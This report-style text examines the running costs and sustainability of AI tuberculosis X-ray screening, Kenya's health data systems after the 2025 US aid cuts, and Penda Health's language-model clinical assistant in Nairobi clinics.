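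These records address the complaint that health workers could not see what had happened to a patient elsewhere, but they do not directly replace a national call centre with its own doctors. Mulisa and colleagues quote a patient who can now call a doctor in the morning and collect medicine in the afternoon, so some phone care exists, but it is unclear how many people can get it. Irembo still works with the ministry on other projects, including the platform for licensing health facilities described in its *Launching Rwanda’s Health Facilities Licensing Platform and Promoting Public Procurement for Innovation* (2024). Rwanda also has newer AI plans, with tools due in more than 50 clinics.

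A future phone service would need a different deal with the insurer. Olaniyi and colleagues report that the community scheme is moving from a fee for each service to *capitation*, a fixed payment made in advance to public primary care providers for the people they look after. Under capitation, a health centre gains when a patient with a cold calls the phone service instead of visiting, because it keeps the payment without having to see the patient. The phone service earns nothing from that call unless the insurer pays it separately or the health centre gives it part of the fixed payment.

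## AI reading of chest X-rays for tuberculosis: what each year of use costs

The costs of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis are easy to find, unlike the price of a Babyl consultation. Published costings from Pakistan, Nigeria and Uganda allow an estimate of what a health ministry would pay each year to keep such a system running.

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. It killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). About half of people with infectious TB have no symptoms, so health workers who ask only about coughs and fevers miss many of them. A chest X-ray can show the disease earlier, but many of the worst-affected countries have few radiologists. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is AI software that reads the X-rays in their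 place.

### From an image to a diagnosis

A screening programme that uses CAD usually works like this:

1. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray, often with a portable machine at a village camp or in a van.
2. The software gives the image a score, for example from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A higher score means that TB is more likely.
3. Staff compare the score with a *threshold* that the programme has chosen, and ask everyone above it for a sample of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs).
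4. A laboratory runs a molecular test on the sputum, often one called Xpert. This is the *confirmatory test*.

Most people with a high score do not have TB. In a large Ugandan trial, staff collected about 161 sputum samples for every 1,000 people they X-rayed, and fewer than six of those samples were positive. A programme that pays for the X-rays and software but runs out of Xpert tests therefore ends up with a long list of people who probably don't have TB.

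The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) since 2021 and kept the recommendation in 2025 (WHO, 2025). Programmes may use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, in populations where WHO already recommends TB screening. The recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of low to moderate certainty, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation and repeated that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment (announcement reprinted by EATG as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

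### Who pays for it

TB programmes in poorer countries depend heavily on a few donors. The Global Fund supplied 66% of the international money that national TB programmes reported in 2022, and USAID supplied 19%, according to *The potential impact of reductions in international donor funding on tuberculosis* (Clark, McQuaid and colleagues, 2025). In 11 of the 79 countries modelled, the Global Fund funded over 90% of the national programme's budget.

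USAID and the Global Fund both depend on the US government, which is the Global Fund's largest contributor. Through the two together, the US government gave 49% of all donor money for TB between 2013 and 2022, according to *Converting donor dependence to domestic ownership*, a 2026 paper on TB financing. USAID's closure in 2025 ended its own funding and put US contributions to the Global Fund at risk.

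These figures cover all TB care, of which CAD is only a small part. The Global Fund is a major backer of the technology. Its director, Peter Sands, said in March 2026 that more than 22 of the countries it supports were using AI-assisted TB screening, Ya Libnan reports.

### What comes back every year

The X-ray machine is the most visible expense, but several others return for as long as the programme runs:

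- **Software.** Some companies charge for each scan and others for each device. Some sell a licence with no end date, but charge separately for yearly support.
- **Warranty and spare parts.** Portable machines wear out sooner than fixed ones. Staff can send them to a central workshop for repair, but somebody has to pay for the parts and the transport.
- **Staff.** CAD can replace a radiologist's reading, but not the radiographer, the driver or the people who register patients and collect sputum. In Carnimeo, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, staff on a screening campaign in Manila describe finding their new roles hard at first and needing training and technical support.
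- **Confirmatory tests.** In Uganda, collecting a sample, testing it and giving the person the result cost about $18.
- **Recalibration.** The programme has to check its threshold again when the software, the X-ray machine or the population changes.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity behind the Manila campaign, uses CAD but criticizes how donors buy it. More than 60% of the people its Manila team diagnosed had reported no symptoms, which gives the charity good reason to use the technology. But in *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), MSF staff put the price of a portable X-ray machine with accessories, CAD and a three-year warranty extension at up to $100,000. They also report seeing CAD systems in several countries that were unused or used incorrectly because there were no protocols or follow-up support.

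They don't say how many systems they saw or where, so this is a warning from experienced users, not an estimate of waste. It fits the old pattern of donors paying for equipment and neglecting upkeep. Some obstacles are regulatory. Some countries, for example, only allow portable machines in X-ray departments with lead-lined walls, which defeats the purpose of buying a portable one.

### Resetting the threshold

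The same X-ray can get a different CAD score from another company's software, or from a new version of the same software. Scores also vary with the X-ray machine and with how common TB and other lung diseases are locally. A threshold that worked last year can therefore lead to too many or too few referrals this year.

The Manila team had to change its threshold twice in its first year, according to Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. Before the team used CAD software, radiologists had referred 35% of people for a sputum test. The team used data from that period to choose a threshold of 25 out of 100, which would have led to the same share of referrals. Two weeks later the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After eight months the referral rate was 32.6%, and 4.9% of everyone screened had confirmed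 TB. The team then raised the threshold to 32, partly because of feedback from staff and others involved. Referrals fell below 25% and confirmed cases fell to 4.2%.

For every 1,000 people screened, the last threshold change avoided at least 76 tests, but the programme also found seven fewer people with TB. Some of that drop may have come from screening a different group of people. If the threshold change caused all of it, the programme missed one case for about every 11 tests it avoided.

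This method is cheap because it relies on referral rates and test results that the programme collects anyway. But staff don't test people who score below the threshold, so nobody knows how many cases the software misses among them. Finding out means testing many people who are not ill. At $18 a test, testing everyone until 100 cases were confirmed would cost about $42,000 in Manila and over $320,000 in Uganda, where TB was much rarer among the people screened. Min and colleagues say that WHO has a toolkit for local calibration, but that some projects lack the time and money to follow it. Many users don't know that they can change the threshold.

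Skipping recalibration can also cost money. If a programme uses a threshold of 0.2 and an update raises every score by 0.1, people who used to score between 0.1 and 0.2 would now need a test. In the Ugandan data, that would raise the number of samples from 112 to 161 per 1,000 people. A team that X-rays 80 people a day, 245 days a year, would run about 960 extra tests a year, costing about $17,000. If an update lowered the scores instead, the programme would spend less on tests but would miss people with tuberculosis.

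Nguyen and colleagues recommend tracking software versions and rechecking performance after any substantial update. A ministry could write this into the purchase contract, which would require the company to announce each update in advance and give the programme the right to stay on the old version until it has checked the new one.

### Three costing studies

The studies from Pakistan, Nigeria and Uganda measured different things, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

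Bashir, Kik and colleagues (2022), in *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies of computer-aided detection*, modelled only the cost of reading the images in Pakistan. They collected prices for four computer-aided detection products and compared them with radiologists' salaries. Garg, John and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, examined the accounts of 66 screening camps for nomadic communities in north-east Nigeria. Johnson, Isooba and colleagues (2026), in *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, timed staff and costed each step during a trial near Kampala, Uganda.

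| Country | Volume | Cost per person screened | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | About 10,000 to 100,000 scans per machine (modelled) | $0.19 to $2.78 | X-ray machines, vans, most staff, confirmatory tests |
| Nigeria | 5,297 people | About $12.40, including tests | Equipment maintenance, the basic TB programme |
| Uganda | 90,668 people | $4.41, or $7.32 with tests | Research costs, some follow-up outside working hours |

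Pakistan's national plan would need about 27.4 million X-rays over four years. Bashir and colleagues estimated that reading them with computer-aided detection (CAD) would cost between $2.65 million and $19.23 million, depending on the product, compared with $23.97 million for radiologists. The cheapest product appears to be less accurate than the other three. CAD saves money only if the country would otherwise have hired radiologists. If there are none to hire, CAD allows more screening but adds to spending.

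The lowest prices also depend on equipment lasting a long time. One product, CAD4TB, costs only $0.27 a scan in a health facility at the highest volume, 100,000 scans. A facility that scans 40 people a day would take about nine years to reach that volume. Support alone for those nine years, at the listed three-year rate, would come to about $0.34 a scan, so the $0.27 can't include support for the whole period.

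The camps in Nigeria cost $65,704 and found 85 people with confirmed TB, or $773 for each. The X-ray machine and the AI licence made up only about 15% of the total, because Garg and colleagues spread their price over five years. Gift baskets for attendees cost slightly more than that share. Spending like this is easy to leave out of a budget for "AI screening", but fewer people might have come without it.

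The Ugandan trial cost less per person than the Nigerian camps but more per case, at $1,299 for each positive test. This was mainly because TB was rarer among the people it screened. About 0.6% of those X-rayed in Uganda had a positive test, compared with 1.6% in Nigeria. If half as many tests had come back positive, the cost per case would have doubled.

Johnson and colleagues also looked at how the threshold affected costs. The trial set it very low, at 0.1, to catch as many cases as possible. Raising it to 0.5 would have cut the average cost per case only slightly, to $1,151, because the programme would still have had to pay for all the X-rays. But lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 cost $2,816 for each additional person found, well above the average.

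### Why volume decides the cost

Most of a screening team's daily cost is fixed, because the team needs a radiographer, a driver and a machine whether ten people come or eighty. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the cost per positive test, $1,299 at the Ugandan trial's average of 47 X-rays a day, would rise to $3,833 at ten X-rays a day and fall to $985 at eighty.

Those figures imply that a team cost roughly $180 a day regardless of how many people it saw. That is $18 per person at 10 people a day, just under $4 at 47, and $2.25 at 80. Going from 10 people to 47 therefore saves far more per person than going from 47 to 80.

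A programme can also be busy on the days it runs and still screen few people over the year. The Nigerian team saw about 80 people at each camp but held only 66 camps in 142 working days, so the $75,000 machine was apparently not in use on more than half of those days.

The general formula is:

cost per scan = yearly fixed cost ÷ scans per year + variable cost per scan

This example assumes one mobile team that works 245 days a year, as in Uganda. The X-ray machine costs $75,000, as in the Nigerian study. The prices for CAD4TB, the software that reads the X-rays, come from the Pakistani study: $2,750 for a computer, $12,750 for a licence with no end date, $1,150 for installation and $5,100 a year for support. The example also assumes that all the equipment lasts five years and that one person in ten needs an $18 confirmatory test, which adds $1.80 to the average cost of a scan. The figures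 for repairs and for staff and transport are invented, and bring the fixed costs close to what the Ugandan team seems to have cost.

| Yearly cost | 10 people a day | 80 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine, one-fifth of the price | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Software, computer and installation, one-fifth of the price | $3,330 | $3,330 |
| Software support | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| X-ray repairs (invented) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
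| Staff and transport (invented) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| **Total fixed cost** | **$44,430** | **$44,430** |
| Scans per year | 2,450 | 19,600 |
| Fixed cost per scan | $18.13 | $2.27 |
| Confirmatory tests per scan | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| **Cost per scan** | **$19.93** | **$4.07** |

The quiet team pays almost five times as much per scan for the same equipment and staff, so a figure such as "$4 a scan" means little without the number of people scanned. A ministry that takes the price from a busy trial and then sends the machine to a small district hospital could badly underestimate the cost per scan.

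The yearly cost also depends on how the company charges. In the Pakistani study, products with per-scan charges cost between $0.20 and $2 a scan. At $1, the busy team would pay $19,600 a year, more than twice the $8,430 that CAD4TB costs in this example with support included. The quiet team would use only $2,450 worth of scans, but these licences started at $10,000 for 10,000 scans, so it would pay the full $10,000 each year if unused scans expired at the end of the year. The prices are several years old and companies negotiate them, so a ministry should ask for its own quotes.

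### The bill when the grant ends

Suppose a donor bought the equipment and paid all the costs for two years. When the grant ends, the ministry doesn't have to buy the machine again straight away, so its first bills are smaller than the totals above:

| Yearly bill for one team | 10 people a day | 80 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| Software support | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| X-ray repairs | $6,000 | $6,000 |
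| Staff and transport | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Confirmatory tests | $4,410 | $35,280 |
| **Total** | **$30,510** | **$61,380** |

The busy team costs far less per scan, but its yearly bill is twice as large. Dividing each team's yearly bill by the $91,650 that the donor spent on equipment gives an r coefficient of about 0.33 for the quiet team and 0.67 for the busy one. The busy team's figure is close to the top of the range Heller found in the 1970s. The ministry would need about $1.2 million a year to run twenty busy teams. Three years after the grant ended, it would also need about $1.8 million to replace all twenty sets of equipment, which would wear out at about the same time.

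Confirmatory tests make up more than half of the busy team's bill, and software support only about 8%. A charge of $1 a scan instead of the yearly support fee would raise the software's share to about a quarter. The ministry would therefore benefit if the donor bought a licence with no end date while the grant was still running, as Kilkari's team did with its voice software in India. The ministry should check whether the price covers updates, because Bashir and colleagues did not estimate the cost of updates and warranties for every product.

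A ministry that can't afford the full cost has better options than stopping screening. In Uganda, raising the AI score threshold for sputum testing from 0.1 to 0.5 would have reduced the number of sputum samples by about 60% and the number of cases found by about 14%. Sending the team out on fewer days would save less, because the support contract and staff salaries would cost the same.

New types of test may also lower costs. WHO's updated guidelines on TB diagnosis recommend simpler tests that can be done closer to the patient, tongue swabs for people who can't produce sputum, and testing several people's samples together where money is very short. Cheaper tests would make CAD screening more affordable, but they would also weaken the case for it, since one of CAD's main purposes is to reduce the number of people who need a test.

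In some places it may even be reasonable to stop using CAD. Staff at the Nigerian camps also asked everyone about symptoms. According to Garg and colleagues, testing everyone with any symptom, without X-rays or AI, would have found 77 of the 85 cases for $48,939. Adding X-rays and CAD found the other eight, at about $2,100 each. This comparison makes testing by symptoms look cheaper than it otherwise would, because many people with symptoms couldn't produce a sputum sample and so cost nothing to test. The results would also be very different in a place like Manila, where most of the people MSF diagnosed had no symptoms. Garg and colleagues estimate that X-rays with CAD become the cheaper way to find a case once more than about 30% of people with TB have no symptoms. At the Nigerian camps, around 10% had none.

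### Did East African pilots close when the subsidies ended?

If the yearly bill is as large as these figures suggest, some CAD projects have probably closed when their grants ended. Joseph (2026), in *From pilot to policy*, an opinion article, states that this happened in East Africa. It makes the claim three times, with slightly different wording. First, hospitals in countries such as Kenya and Rwanda "struggled to pay" for software subscriptions and data storage after donor funding ended. Later, several East African pilots "shut down" when the subsidies expired. Finally, a summary table lists TB tools "collapsing" in the region. Only the first and mildest version has citations, and there are three:

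- *Artificial intelligence-based computer aided detection (AI-CAD) in the fight against tuberculosis* (2023) is a social-science study of how CAD spread through global health. Its abstract describes CAD as "not yet fully implemented in routine use" and mentions no closures.
- Clark and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how many more people would fall ill and die of TB if donors cut their funding. They discuss no CAD projects.
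- Mandal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *A deadly equation*, also modelled the effect of US cuts, in 26 countries. They mention that aid programmes have closed, but none that used CAD.

The two models forecast disease, so they could not be evidence that a particular hospital had stopped paying for its software. Joseph also cites two sources for what the article calls a WHO report on CAD. One is a summary of a 2018 African digital health summit, and the other is the South African study of MomConnect, CommCare and the two death-review programs, none of which was an AI system at the time.

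The claim may still be true, as the article may be repeating something that people in the field know from experience. But the article names no hospital, product or date, so readers can't check the claim, and other writers should not cite it as evidence that CAD pilots have closed.

The effects of the 2025 US funding cuts are better documented for TB services in general than for CAD. *From dependence to self-reliance*, a paper from November 2025, cites community surveys that recorded immediate programme shutdowns and supply shortages. Ndjeka, Kubjane and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of US funding cuts and stop work orders on TB services*, reported that the cuts had hit both TB services and research in South Africa hard. CAD would be vulnerable in a programme affected this way even with a valid licence, because a team with no driver or no Xpert tests can't do much with a score.

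There are also signs that use has continued. More than a year after the cuts began, Sands gave the figure of more than 22 countries. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* describes a portable machine with AI at Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya, but the article is undated and may predate the cuts. WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) reports that governments are putting more of their own money into TB. This is encouraging, but a government can spend more on drugs and nurses and still rely on donors to pay for the software.

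None of these sources describes a CAD pilot that closed because its subsidy ended, or a government that renewed a CAD licence with its own money. The Global Fund's role makes such cases harder to recognise. It raises money in three-year rounds, and a country can move from one grant to the next without ever paying for CAD itself. A system can therefore run for many years and seem to have outlasted its subsidy while still depending on donor money.

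The data to settle this probably exist. CAD companies that charge by the scan have to count scans, and the Global Fund could ask for monthly totals from each machine it pays for. Comparing those totals with the dates when grants and licences ended would show whether use stopped when funding did, and which machines were already idle. MSF saw systems go unused for lack of guidance and support. If the licence on one of those systems later lapsed, the hospital could truthfully report that the subsidy had ended and the project had closed, even though nobody had used the software for months.

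## Kenya in 2025: national health data systems after US funding stopped

By 2025 Kenya's main health databases were far past the pilot stage. They were national, health workers used them routinely, and the health ministry was responsible for them. But the US government paid for much of their upkeep, and that money stopped within weeks of its freeze on foreign aid in January 2025. Although these were ordinary databases, not AI systems, the episode is a good test of how well an established system runs after its main funder leaves.

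### The systems and who kept them running

| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Kenya Health Information System (KHIS) | Collects national totals from health facilities for planning and disease tracking |
| KenyaEMR | Holds medical records for HIV care, including treatment history and results |
| Chanjo KE | Tracks vaccination coverage and vaccine stocks |
| Damu KE | Tracks blood donations and supplies |
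| KEMSA I-LMIS | Manages stocks at KEMSA, the national medical supplies agency |

*Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (Muchangi, 2025) reports that the US funded most of Kenya's health record systems. The government managed most of the platforms, but USAID-funded organisations operated the servers they ran on. The blood system also had World Bank funding, which was due to end in March 2025.

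USAID's *Health IT Fact Sheet* (2022) describes a project called Health IT, based at the University of Nairobi, that maintained and improved KHIS, supported electronic medical records and ran a data centre that backed up the ministry's systems. The project's budget for 2016 to 2023 was $24.76 million, or roughly $3.5 million a year, which also covered some work outside health, such as a child protection database.

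### Seven weeks from the freeze to the warning

President Trump suspended foreign aid on 20 January 2025. On 10 March, Kenya's health ministry sent President William Ruto and his cabinet a briefing on the damage, according to Devex's *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of ‘domino effect’ of US health cuts*. The briefing named seven data platforms, including all five in the table, that already had "maintenance gaps and technology shortages", as Muchangi quotes it. Health officials also complained in March that they had lost back-end access, which they needed to analyse the underlying data in new ways.

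The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported from the same briefing that the freeze had left a gap of 30.9 billion shillings. Health information systems accounted for 140 million shillings of that (about $1.1 million), or less than half a percent. This is well below the yearly budget of the old USAID project, so the figure may exclude staff employed by outside organisations, or cover only part of a year.

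Even a small sum is hard to find at short notice. Kenya's financial year runs from July to June, so the freeze came in the middle of a budget that had presumably counted on US support. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, reported in *Impact of US funding freeze on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) that in mid-March the government was still working out the cost of replacing US-funded staff and services for a supplementary budget. The government had said it would cover a shortfall of 24.9 billion shillings if diplomacy failed, but it is unclear whether any of that money reached the data systems.

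### Did Kenya lose access to its records?

The Standard's story caused alarm, and the ministry issued a statement denying that the cuts had affected patients' records (quoted in Etyang, 2025, *MoH*). In the same week, UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) described KHIS as out of service.

| Date in 2025 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Ministry's internal briefing | Platforms lack maintenance and technology |
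| 27 March | The Standard | HIV data is missing and some patients rely on paper files |
| 1 April | UNAIDS | KHIS "has been down due to the US funding cuts" |
| 3 April | Ministry's public statement | Patient records are safe on ministry servers, with no effect on access |
| 2 June | Muchangi | HIV officials still lack full access to US-supported systems |

Some of these accounts are compatible. The ministry's statement was about individual patients' records, while KHIS holds totals, such as how many people each facility has treated, so a nurse could open a patient's file even when nobody in Nairobi could see the national figures.

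The accounts of where the data was stored are harder to reconcile. The ministry said its own servers held the HIV data, while Muchangi reports that US-funded organisations ran the servers for most platforms. TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* reports that the data was stored in the United States. Different systems may have had different hosts, but TechCabal's account fits poorly with USAID's description of a data centre at the University of Nairobi, even though that centre was for backup.

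The UNAIDS evidence is also weaker than it seems. UNAIDS first stated as a fact that KHIS was down, but three days later its second bulletin attributed the loss of access to "media reports", so some of the accounts may not be independent of each other. *Data Protection Office Begins Probe* (Kenyans.co.ke, 2025) reports that Kenya's data commissioner opened an inquiry on 28 March into whether The Standard's story was true. It is unclear what the inquiry found.

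Kenya probably did lose access to some national data, but the claim that HIV patients' records had disappeared altogether looks exaggerated. The UNAIDS bulletin of 13 March covers closed clinics and supply problems but doesn't mention data systems, which suggests that the KHIS outage began, or became widely known, in the second half of the month. Some officials still lacked full access at the start of June, so the partial loss lasted at least two months. None of these accounts gives a date when full access returned.

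### Effects on care and disease tracking

Maurine Murenga, who founded a charity for children and adolescents with HIV, told The Standard that some clinics could no longer open patients' records. Some staff asked patients to bring in their labelled medicine bottles, or samples of the tablets if they couldn't read or didn't know the names of their drugs. A mistake could put someone on the wrong treatment. This one campaigner's account doesn't show how many clinics had the problem.

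UNAIDS reported that the KHIS outage hampered monthly reports on HIV services and Kenya's contribution to global AIDS monitoring. Most other accounts warned of possible damage. Nation's *How US funding freeze derails Kenya's tracking of disease outbreaks*, for example, lists the government's fears of cyberattacks, high licence fees and slower detection of outbreaks.

Physicians for Human Rights' *The System is Folding in on Itself* (2025) states that disease surveillance had deteriorated by mid-2025. The group heard from only 30 people, and the replies it quotes are mostly about medicines, staff and services. The report also cites an estimate that US money supported about 41,500 health workers, 18% of the workforce, and reports that 37,000 of them stopped work in February. Losing that many workers would have harmed record-keeping even if the servers had kept running.

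Kenya's Demographic and Health Survey, a household survey that the country had carried out seven times since 1989, also stopped when its US funding ended. The effects will take longer to appear, because the last results date from 2022 and the survey normally takes place every five years.

### Money changed, but leadership didn't

Sponsorship and funding usually go together, but in Kenya the money stopped because of a political decision in Washington unrelated to the databases' quality or leadership. Seven weeks later the ministry was reporting maintenance gaps, so years of routine use had given the systems little protection. However, none of the accounts from 2025 describes a national system closing permanently.

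The episode provides much less evidence about leadership, because the same ministry was responsible for all the main systems and there is no well-led system to compare with a badly led one. The missing budget line could reflect weak leadership, since a determined sponsor might have secured $1.1 million a year long before 2025. But it could also reflect a sensible decision to spend the money on medicines while the US was willing to pay for servers, much as Over's model of donors and governments would predict. The ministry's budget requests from before the freeze would help to settle this.

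### Moving the data to Kenya

In May 2025 the health minister, Aden Duale, told the World Health Assembly that African countries should invest in "secure, locally managed data systems". TechCabal reported that Kenya would move its platforms to local servers, but gave no cost and said the timing was unclear.

Local hosting makes it harder for a foreign government to cut off access, but somebody still has to pay for it. The University of Nairobi's data centre was already in Kenya but depended on US money.

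The plan is now part of a larger one. The government is replacing separate systems with TaifaCare, a national system for hospital records, laboratories, pharmacies and billing, and storing the data in a national health cloud. In December 2025, TaifaCare was in 1,500 public facilities, and the target for 2028 was 8,000. Ouma Oluga, a senior ministry official, was therefore at best describing the design when he said that month that all hospitals plug into "one pipeline" and that the government stores all the registries, according to Njaaga (2025), in *Oluga*.

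In 2026 the government ordered all public hospitals to move to a new digital system, as Kahenda reports in *New digital system will improve hospital services, says Duale*. That October the head of the Digital Health Agency, which runs the national systems, said the work of connecting hospitals, insurers and medicine suppliers was still under way, according to allAfrica. The government does not seem to have published a separate cost for moving the data.

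The governor of Murang'a County accused the national government of disrupting care and putting patients at risk by shutting down AfyaKE, according to Kariuki in *'It is inhumane': Kang'ata takes on Duale over AfyaKE shutdown*. AfyaKE was one of the seven platforms named in the March 2025 briefing. It apparently outlasted the loss of US money, but the national government then replaced it with a different system.

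### Who pays under the US-Kenya health agreement

A sponsor whose funding disappears can look for another donor, and Kenya's new donor was the old one. On 4 December 2025 the two governments signed a five-year health agreement under which the US would provide $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. The U.S. Government and Government of Kenya's *Cooperation Framework* (2025) sets aside $175 million of the US money for data systems:

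| US financial year | Planned US funding for data systems |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 million |
| 2027 | $75 million |
| 2028 | $50 million |
| 2029 | $10 million |
| 2030 | $10 million |

This money is for developers, engineers, cloud computing, licences and equipment, so it mixes capital and running costs. Kenya "intends to pay" for any continuing licence, cloud and hardware costs that the US does not cover. The text gives no amount for Kenya's share, and that list of costs does not mention the salaries of the people who maintain the software.

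US funding would fall by 80% in 2029, shortly after TaifaCare was due to reach all 8,000 facilities. If half of the $155 million planned for the first three years is capital spending, and yearly running costs are a quarter of that capital (both invented figures), the systems would cost about $19 million a year to run. Kenya would have to pay $9 million of that in 2029, and all of it once the agreement ended.

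The penalties give Kenya little reason to prioritize data systems. The US can reduce or stop its funding if Kenya misses its specific commitments on laboratory supplies, other medical supplies and health workers, but Kenya has no such commitment on data systems. A treasury official with a fixed budget would do better to pay for medicines first and delay paying for cloud services. Kenya also promised to raise its total health spending, and money for data systems might count towards that. But the Center for Global Development, a research institute, points out that the agreements published so far don't precisely define what counts.

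All the funding was subject to availability, and either government could withdraw with six months' notice. Six months' notice is much better than the sudden stop of 2025, but it is shorter than the year or more that a new budget item can take.

### The court case

Opponents took the agreement to court within weeks, mainly over privacy and the lack of public consultation. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* reported that the agreement would allow sensitive health data to be shared for up to 25 years. The US replied that the data would not identify anyone and would belong to Kenya. The Consumer Federation of Kenya also warned against outside control of cloud storage, according to allAfrica, and Senator Okiya Omtatah questioned whether the government could take on financial commitments without Parliament.

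The High Court blocked the agreement on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal lifted the block in May 2026 and explained in October that stopping the programme could lead to deaths, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. Between May and October, the two governments signed an agreement to begin the work, with US money going through the Kenyan government instead of outside organisations. Kahenda (2026), in *Kenya, US seal Sh325b health deal as G2G funding model takes effect*, writes that the court had dismissed the case by then. In fact, the court had only allowed the programme to continue while the case went on.

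On 8 December 2026 the High Court struck down both the framework and the related data-sharing agreement. Justice Patricia Nyaundi ruled that the government had not properly involved the public, and she refused to suspend the ruling for 30 days, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) reports that both agreements were void immediately. The reported grounds concern how the government made the agreements and do not settle who should pay for the databases.

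The timing was bad for the data systems because the US financial year with the largest of the five instalments, $75 million, had begun on 1 October. It is unclear how much the US had already paid, or whether the two governments will try again with proper consultation.

### AI built on the same records

The agreement also included plans to add machine-learning tools to TaifaCare to support clinical decisions, and to use other AI tools to help detect outbreaks and forecast demand for medical supplies. All of these tools need data from the systems that were not adequately maintained in 2025, and much of their funding was to come from the agreement, which the court has struck down.

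Partial data is more dangerous than a complete database outage, because staff will probably notice if the AI stops altogether. Suppose 100 clinics each report 20 malaria cases a month, and then 30 of them lose their connection. The reported national total falls from 2,000 to 1,400, even though the number of cases hasn't changed. A forecasting model that treats the missing reports as zeros would register a 30% drop in malaria and could recommend sending fewer medicines. A count of how many clinics had reported would reveal the mistake, as long as someone still had the job of checking it.

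An AI adviser that relies only on what a clinician types in could keep working without the database. But it would have no record of which HIV drugs a patient was already taking, so the clinician would again have to ask for the medicine bottle. The yearly cost of an AI tool that needs patient histories therefore includes part of the cost of keeping those records available, even if another budget pays for it.

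## Language-model assistants in Kenyan and Rwandan clinics: who pays after the grant

Penda Health is a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians use AI Consult, which checks their notes while the patient is still in the clinic. The assistant is built on a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) and works from Penda's own records, so it does not need the national databases that had problems when US funding stopped in 2025. The model costs about four cents a visit, but most of the yearly cost comes from other things. Two large studies have not shown that patients recover better when clinicians use the assistant.

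### What the assistant does during a visit

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. The officer types notes into an electronic record. When the officer finishes an important field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name. It also sends instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good answers. The reply takes less than three seconds on average and has one of three colours:

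- **Green** means no concern, and the officer sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a possible danger. The officer has to acknowledge the warning before going on, but can leave the plan unchanged.

WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. The visit took place some months after the tool's trial ended, so Penda seems to have kept using it.

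Penda introduced electronic records in 2017 and simple automatic reminders, without AI, in 2019. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of the reminders and other work on quality. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of AI Consult, in 2024, and did so in only about 60% of visits. A ministry whose clinics still use paper would have to pay for the earlier steps too.

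### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the assistant in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda assigned the assistant at random, with 57 clinicians in the group that had it and 49 in the group that didn't. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the paper's headline figure of 39,849 appears to be an error). OpenAI funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

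A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The main results cover the last seven weeks:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Errors were still very common with the assistant. The figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with it, compared with about 57% without it.

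The doctors could only judge what the clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so a clinician who examined a child the same way as before but recorded more would get a better score. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions. But two doctors reading the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error.

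Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.23).

Getting clinicians to act on the software's warnings also took a lot of work. In the first month, they often ignored red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore came from both the software and the coaching.

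### The trial: no clear change in patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the assistant. The trial ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and used AI Consult 2.0, which the researchers describe as almost identical to the tool in the first study. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the assistant and 51 to work without it, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda free computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

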